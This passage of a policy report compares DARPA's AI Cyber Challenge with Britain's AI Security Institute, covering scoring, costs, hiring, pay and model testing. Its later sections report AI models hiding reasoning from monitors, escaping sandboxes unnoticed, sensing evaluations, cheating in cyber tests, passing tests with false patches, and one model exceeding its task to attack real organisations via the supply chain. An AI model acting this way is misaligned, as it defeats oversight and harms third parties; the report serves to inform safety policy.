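Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models for the final, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the scored round, a team could spend up to $50,000 on models and $85,000 on cloud computing. The rules cut the systems off from the rest of the internet and required finalists to publish their code, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system.

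The organisers copied 24 real software projects and planted 63 flaws in them, mostly modelled on old bugs. They wrote new versions of these bugs so that a language model could not just remember the answer from its training data. In some challenges the flaw could be anywhere in the program, while in others it was in a recent change to the code, such as a developer might submit. The systems worked by themselves for about 143 hours.

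*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scoring worked. An input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program, earned one or two points. A repair earned three to six, because it saves a developer more work. Systems also earned up to a point for judging whether an automated warning was genuine, and could gain or lose seven points depending on whether they grouped related findings correctly. A last-minute answer was worth half as much as an immediate one. Inaccurate systems also lost points, but one that was right only half the time lost 6% of its score on a challenge.

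| Team | Members | Final score | Spent on models and computing | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities | 392.8 | $103,300 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | A small New York security company | 219.4 | $39,600 | $3 million |
| Theori | AI and security specialists in the US and South Korea | 210.7 | $31,800 | $1.5 million |

The spending figures come from Trail of Bits (2025). Of the other four finalists, three were academic teams and one came from industry. In The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who led Team Atlanta, described the team as a mix of security researchers, engineers and programmers. A federal agency would have struggled to hire such a team, partly because many members worked in South Korea.

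### How many flaws the teams found and repaired

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. In the semifinal, the teams had found 22 of 59 and repaired 15. DARPA originally announced 70 planted flaws for the final and later corrected the number to 63, so some older accounts give lower success rates. DARPA also states in one place on the corrected page that teams repaired 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the teams found.

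The count of real flaws, which were in the software before the contest, is less settled. DARPA reported 18 flaws and 11 repairs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 repairs in the competition database. The security company Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, but Woeste explains that some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. The developers of Apache POI, for instance, warn users to expect errors when the software processes documents, so an input that only causes an error does not count as one. The totals probably differ because checking continued after the announcement and because people disagree about what to call a vulnerability.

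DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which sounds remarkably cheap. The award presentation by the contest's programme manager (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*) defines this as the cost of one success, whether that was a triggering input, a repair, a judgement about a warning or a correct grouping. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models. At $152 each, that would be nearly 2,400 successes, so the figure must include many results about the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that the teams repaired gives

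$359,000 ÷ 43 ≈ $8,300.

This figure is too high as an estimate for one system, because seven teams duplicated each other's work and also found real flaws. It also leaves out two years of salaries, so it understates the cost of the research. The prize money alone was about 85 times the computing bill.

### What separated the winners from the rest

Zhang and colleagues found that the largest differences in score came from reliability, so the scores are a poor guide to which team had the best AI. One challenge used Wireshark, a network analysis program that takes up about a terabyte of disk space when prepared for testing. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until about then but scored very little afterward, probably because their systems ran out of disk space. Another team's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Theori also submitted so many wrong answers that the accuracy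 penalty moved it from second place to third.

To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program many altered inputs until it fails, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly repaired 33 when given an input that triggered each one. The researchers concluded that a team could have finished in the top three by running such tools reliably. Language models helped most when the flaw was in a recent change, or when an input had to satisfy complicated rules to reach the faulty code. Several of the researchers come from institutions that competed or helped with the contest, but they discuss Team Atlanta's failures as well as its success.

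Their most worrying result is that experts found that 20 of the 53 Claude Code repairs that passed every automatic test were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause. One stopped an image library from crashing but left the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better, with about 16% and 21% of their repairs wrong, but a hospital would not want to install those automatically. A person still has to read each repair, so automation saves less work than the average of 45 minutes per patch suggests.

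### The tools after the contest

All seven finalists released their systems, but other people had trouble using them. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud computers, with hundreds of dollars to spend on each challenge. Many open-source projects have a few volunteers and almost no budget. DARPA and ARPA-H offered teams another $1.4 million to adapt the technology to real infrastructure.

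Team Atlanta started OSS-CRS, a shared framework meant to let people run the systems outside the contest and combine their best parts. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed group, took over the project in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system.

These systems have found real flaws since the contest. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain found 62 in 26 projects, of which developers had confirmed 43 and repaired 36. Team Atlanta found 25 more using OSS-CRS, and the team 42-b3yond-6ug found 22, including 12 in the Linux kernel and related software. These results are useful but modest for a year when general-purpose models were finding flaws faster than people could repair them.

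OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, in November 2026, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). The contest systems mostly relied on models such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now far behind current models. A team can put a newer model in its system, but a better model also needs less help from the surrounding software. Testing the updated systems and a general-purpose model on the same new flaws would show how much DARPA's investment still adds.

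The parts that check results may stay useful longest, because finding more flaws helps little if nobody can tell which are serious and whether the proposed repairs are safe. Open-source developers already receive many worthless AI-generated reports, so Ada Logics confirmed each of the contest's findings before anyone sent it to them. The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse has a similar job.

The contest also left the government with open code, a record of how each system behaved, and at least one programme manager who knew the field well. Most of the practical skill stayed with the teams. The teams also depended on a few suppliers, with about 94% of their spending on models going to Anthropic and OpenAI. The model developers gave credits to every finalist and did not judge the results, which limited their influence over the contest. But the teams used models already on sale and learned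 little about how the companies had made them.

### Copies of DARPA

Congress and several administrations have tried to repeat DARPA's success elsewhere. IARPA in the intelligence agencies and ARPA-E in the Energy Department both follow DARPA's approach to ambitious, risky research.

The best evidence on ARPA-E is mixed. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Energy*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues compared 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and similar firms. The funded companies produced more patents than any of the comparison groups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean-energy start-ups. With only 25 funded companies, the study could have missed a moderate effect. ARPA-E may also have chosen inventive firms that would have patented a lot anyway.

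A likely reason for ARPA-E's weaker business results is the lack of a customer. The Defense Department can buy what DARPA's teams invent, even when no company would yet pay for it. The Energy Department does not buy power stations for the country, so an ARPA-E project has to persuade utilities and private investors. The Congressional Research Service lists DARPA's role as a first user of new technology and its close ties to senior defence officials among the explanations for its success. Even DARPA has trouble getting the armed services to adopt its inventions, which the Congressional Research Service named as an issue for Congress.

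Agencies modelled on DARPA may also receive only some of its hiring powers. The law that gives DARPA 140 special posts gives ten other defence bodies fewer. US Cyber Command may fill ten, and cannot pay as much as DARPA. The Defense Department's office for AI had five, but its authority to use them expired at the end of 2024. An agency with so few of these posts can hire some excellent people, but they will spend much of their time dealing with colleagues who work under the ordinary rules.

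Independence is harder to write into law. DARPA was separate from the Army, Navy and Air Force from the start and could work on ideas that none of them had requested. A new agency inside a department with urgent problems will face pressure to work on those first. Its managers also need permission to fail, which is easier to give at DARPA, with its six decades of famous successes, than at a new agency that could be shut down after its first expensive failure.

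### Which AI problems suit this model

The AI Cyber Challenge had nearly everything a DARPA programme needs. The organisers knew where they had planted the flaws, so they could score the answers. Several approaches looked promising, and seven teams could try them at once. The semifinal also exposed a scoring mistake in time to correct it. A system could get credit for a repair only if it had first triggered the flaw itself, which was unfair to systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested every repair against the triggering inputs from all the teams.

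Similar contests could work for detecting hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, or for finding a backdoor that the organisers trained into a model with public weights. In both cases someone knows the right answer and can keep it from the competitors. The scoring rules would need care, because teams will aim for whatever earns points. A contest that counted only passed tests would reward false repairs like those Zhang and colleagues found.

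DARPA also takes on AI problems where success is harder to measure. Its AI Quantified programme, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical methods that could guarantee what an AI system can do. Ordinary tests can only estimate this from a sample of questions. It is easy to tell when a team has produced a proof, but the proof's assumptions may hold for a small model and fail for a frontier one. Programme managers therefore need to set milestones on increasingly large models, because otherwise a team could meet every target without producing anything CAISI could use.

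DARPA's approach is much less suitable for routine testing of frontier models. Developers keep releasing new models, so the testing has no natural end, and the results are comparable only if someone runs the same tests in the same way for years. That requires staff who remember why an earlier test gave misleading results, but DARPA's manager would leave within a few years and the teams would move to other contracts.

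Access to unreleased models is an even bigger obstacle. A developer has to trust whoever receives them, and CAISI built its access through agreements that it later renegotiated and extended. Giving the same model to seven competing teams, some with members abroad or employed by other technology companies, would make a leak more likely. DARPA could choose one cleared team, but it would then lose the competition between approaches that makes its programmes useful.

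DARPA could instead pay outside teams to develop a testing method using models with public weights, then give the method to CAISI or the NSA to use on unreleased ones. The receiving office would need to join the programme early, so that its staff understood the method and could tell the teams what the office needed. But CAISI has a small staff, and anyone it assigned to a DARPA programme would have less time to test models.

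## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute: hiring specialists into government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI, but the British government aimed from the start to hire frontier AI specialists as staff. This makes AISI the best available test of the claim that such people will not work for a government. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests, and in 2026 one of its tests harmed people outside the laboratory.

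### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the country's Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

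When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported "over 50 years of collective experience" among its researchers, who had worked at places such as DeepMind, Microsoft and the nonprofit Redwood Research. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 years. These totals are flattering, because ten people with five years each make 50, and they do not show how many of the researchers had trained a large model. But the team kept growing, and AISI had more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and over three times as many two years later.

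The taskforce used outsiders while it recruited. Yarin Gal became research director but kept a post at Oxford, and the two founders of a nonprofit came on secondment. Trail of Bits, later a prizewinner in DARPA's cyber contest, worked with the taskforce on security. Even so, Hogarth's team said its hardest task was persuading leading researchers to join the government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The reasons included pay, the prestige of the AI companies and the chance to learn there.

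The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in 2025. It is still a directorate of DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The ministry's most senior official answers for the institute's spending, ministers answer to Parliament for its work, and the usual Treasury controls apply. Because the institute is part of the ministry, ministers can change its remit without new legislation.

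### Hiring without open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of this recruitment, that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the commission adapted this power. Under a pilot of "class approvals", it approved a type of job and a hiring process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then appoint a small number of people within those limits. The commission monitored the results, raised DSIT's allowance as the reporting improved,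 and has since extended the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of most people who get senior jobs this way. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists, for example, the institute's head of testing, on a temporary appointment of 24 months. A manager could still favour a former colleague, but outsiders can see who got the job. The commission gives no figure for how quickly AISI now hires, so it is unclear whether the institute has matched the one-week norm it was competing with.

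For technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, whereas CAISI's staff must be US citizens. New recruits need a basic security check. Higher clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California to join AISI could start on unclassified tests soon but might wait years to do the most secret work.

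### Pay

AISI pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a technical allowance, outside the standard pay framework for government technologists. AISI's September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, gives the pay rates for people who try to break models' safeguards.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
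| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

These salaries are very high for a British official. When the institute first advertised, at £85,000 to £135,000, the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $189,000, below the $197,200 cap on ordinary US federal salaries and far below the $253,100 that agencies can offer for critical positions. Pay is generally lower in Britain, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the American pay cap is not the main reason CAISI is smaller.

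Salaries are not the main reason the institute is expensive, either. Employing a hundred people at the top rate would cost £14.5 million a year before pension contributions, less than a quarter of the institute's £66 million budget for 2025/26.

### Who stays

The evidence that AISI can attract specialists is much stronger than the evidence that it can keep them. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the Prime Minister, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

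The institute's leadership has changed often. Ollie Ilott, an official from the Prime Minister's office, ran the taskforce in 2023. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, later served as interim director. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Chris Summerfield has replaced Gal as research director. Paul Christiano, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board, went on to lead AI safety at CAISI.

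AISI publishes the size of its technical staff but not how many people leave or where they go. It seems concerned about losing staff, since it has advertised a £44,620-a-year job leading its work on pay, reward and retention. Its two-year appointments also make some departures certain, and have much the same benefits and drawbacks as the short terms of DARPA's programme managers. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* credits the institute's mission and hiring exemptions with bringing in specialists, and adds that doing the same across the public sector will take more effort.

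### The budget and the outside teams

DSIT planned to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the four years, the new money would raise the yearly budget to £90 million. AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers under programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so it does not have to buy all its own computing.

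AISI also funds outside teams to do some of the work. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. If all of it went to those projects, they would average £450,000 each. An earlier scheme on "systemic safety", or how society copes with AI, made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems.

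Unlike DARPA, AISI has permanent teams working on the problems it pays others to study. Its researchers can judge proposals and use good results in their next test without waiting for another agency to adopt them.

### Why developers let the institute in

The taskforce asked AI companies for access to their models before it had much to offer them. By September 2023, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the Prime Minister "deep model access" for the taskforce's researchers. AISI has since added voluntary collaborations, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

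These arrangements allow the institute to test models before and after release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. Its staff can also see some of how the companies develop models. In July 2026 AISI described attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to supervise their own AI. An outsider with a normal account could not carry out such attacks.

In return, developers get experts who attack their models and report what they find. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies use the results to strengthen their safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models,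 roughly a 40-fold improvement. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The institute cannot take credit for the whole improvement, since the companies have their own red teams, but the companies have an obvious reason to keep working with it.

Experienced testers also notice problems with the tests themselves. AISI's staff found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and that limiting an agent's computing can hide part of its ability. If testers missed either problem, ministers would get figures that seemed precise but were wrong.

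### Testing with the Americans

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share research and model access, and exchange staff. They published the results of a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

AISI and CAISI continued to work together after the change of American administration. In July 2026 they assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models. AISI published the result more than a month after White House officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews.

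Each office also measured the Chinese model GLM-5.2 using its own method, which allows a rough check on both. On AISI's cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed on cyber tasks like an Anthropic model that was four months old, which is at the low end of AISI's range. The agreement gives some confidence in both results, but less if the two offices used some of the same public tests.

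### The December 2026 report on monitoring

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's pre-release tests to study whether monitoring still works. They concluded that many of the properties it relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

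凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the main experiments. The researchers first tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working, since a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about six. The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words.

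Another experiment put models in a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, and told them to get out. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to try in 64% of all runs. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total:

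(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16.

The 45% figure is the better measure of what the model can do, and the 16% figure is the better measure of how often it did so when asked. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

In 96% of cases in a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. But a model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. Testers would learn more by comparing cases where Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility with cases where it did not, but this is difficult when only 4% of cases are in the second group.

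The results were unflattering to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the institute named all three companies' models. The newest model in the sandbox experiment escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, but the institute identified it only by the code name DERWENT and did not name its developer, so outsiders cannot use that result to decide whether to trust a particular product. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls monitorability a priority for its research.

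### A test that reached real people

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that one of its cyber tests had gone wrong. Testers had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had switched off its cyber safeguards and given it internet access, as was then their standard practice, to match the tools an attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One run included a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target through software or services it depends on.

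AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and redesigned the tests with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By the start of October it could resume most of its evaluations, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

A hundred specialists had not prevented this. An agency that tests dangerous models on its own systems risks an accident, so it needs security engineers as much as AI researchers. Their expertise did help afterwards. In September, AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, it published its own investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour alongside Anthropic's.

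### Goodwill, enforcement and company ties

AISI, like CAISI, depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and it may soften findings to keep its access, even if no company asks it to. The December report is some evidence against this, since it made faults in the developers' models public, but it doesn't rule out that AISI softened some wording or kept other findings private. OpenAI and Anthropic also have other business with the government, and are offering up to £200 million in model credits to a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity.

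AISI also cannot stop a release. It has responded to this point by presenting itself as a scientific body. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" but wants to help write good practice that could later inform formal standards. This describes its job fairly, but doesn't establish who would act if a developer ignored a serious warning.

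The movement of staff to and from companies creates the same conflicts of interest as at US agencies. The taskforce responded in 2023 that its staff would follow the ministry's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the civil service's business appointment rules, which can delay or limit the jobs officials take after leaving. Engineers who follow these rules still know their former employers' secrets, and strict enforcement would discourage the recruits AISI needs most. The institute could make the problem easier to judge by publishing how many technical staff join from each developer and how many later return to a developer.

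Some critics also think that changing "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name narrowed its attention to hackers and weapons, leaving less for social harms such as bias. AISI defended the change in its review of 2025, calling the new remit "clearer" and "more focused". Its research is broader than the name suggests. Since the change, it has studied whether chatbots mislead voters, how AI persuades people, why models flatter their users, and how much AI speeds up office work. Bias is less prominent in its published work.

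### What the United States could copy

The United States could copy the class approval fairly easily. OPM already authorises direct hiring for AI jobs, and it could approve a standard technical interview for frontier model testers, let CAISI appoint people who passed, and publish their names. It would not need to raise their pay above the current legal limit. Hiring foreign researchers would be harder, though a president could relax the 1976 order that restricts competitive-service jobs to citizens. They could work on unclassified tests such as the GLM-5.2 evaluation, but not on the classified benchmark.

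The exemption might be easier to abuse in the United States. An independent commission oversees its use in Britain, while OPM's director serves the President. An administration that wanted loyal testers could use the exemption to hire them, so Congress would probably want an outside body to review the appointments.

Britain's long-term funding is harder for the United States to reproduce. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so a four-year spending plan is nearly guaranteed. Congress decides each year how much CAISI receives and can ignore the President's request, though it could approve money that stays available for several years.

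The institute has also lasted from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government to Andy Burnham's premiership, with support from the Prime Minister's office throughout. Its survival owes more to political agreement than to legal protection. Because it is a directorate of DSIT, a hostile prime minister could dismantle it more easily than an American president could close an office that Congress had written into law. The bills to give CAISI a statutory basis would therefore provide legal protection that AISI lacks.

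CAISI could start learning from the British staff sooner. The 2024 agreement provides for exchanges of experts, so an American tester could spend a year in London and bring back AISI's methods, including what it learned from the August incident. This would not require a new law or a larger budget.
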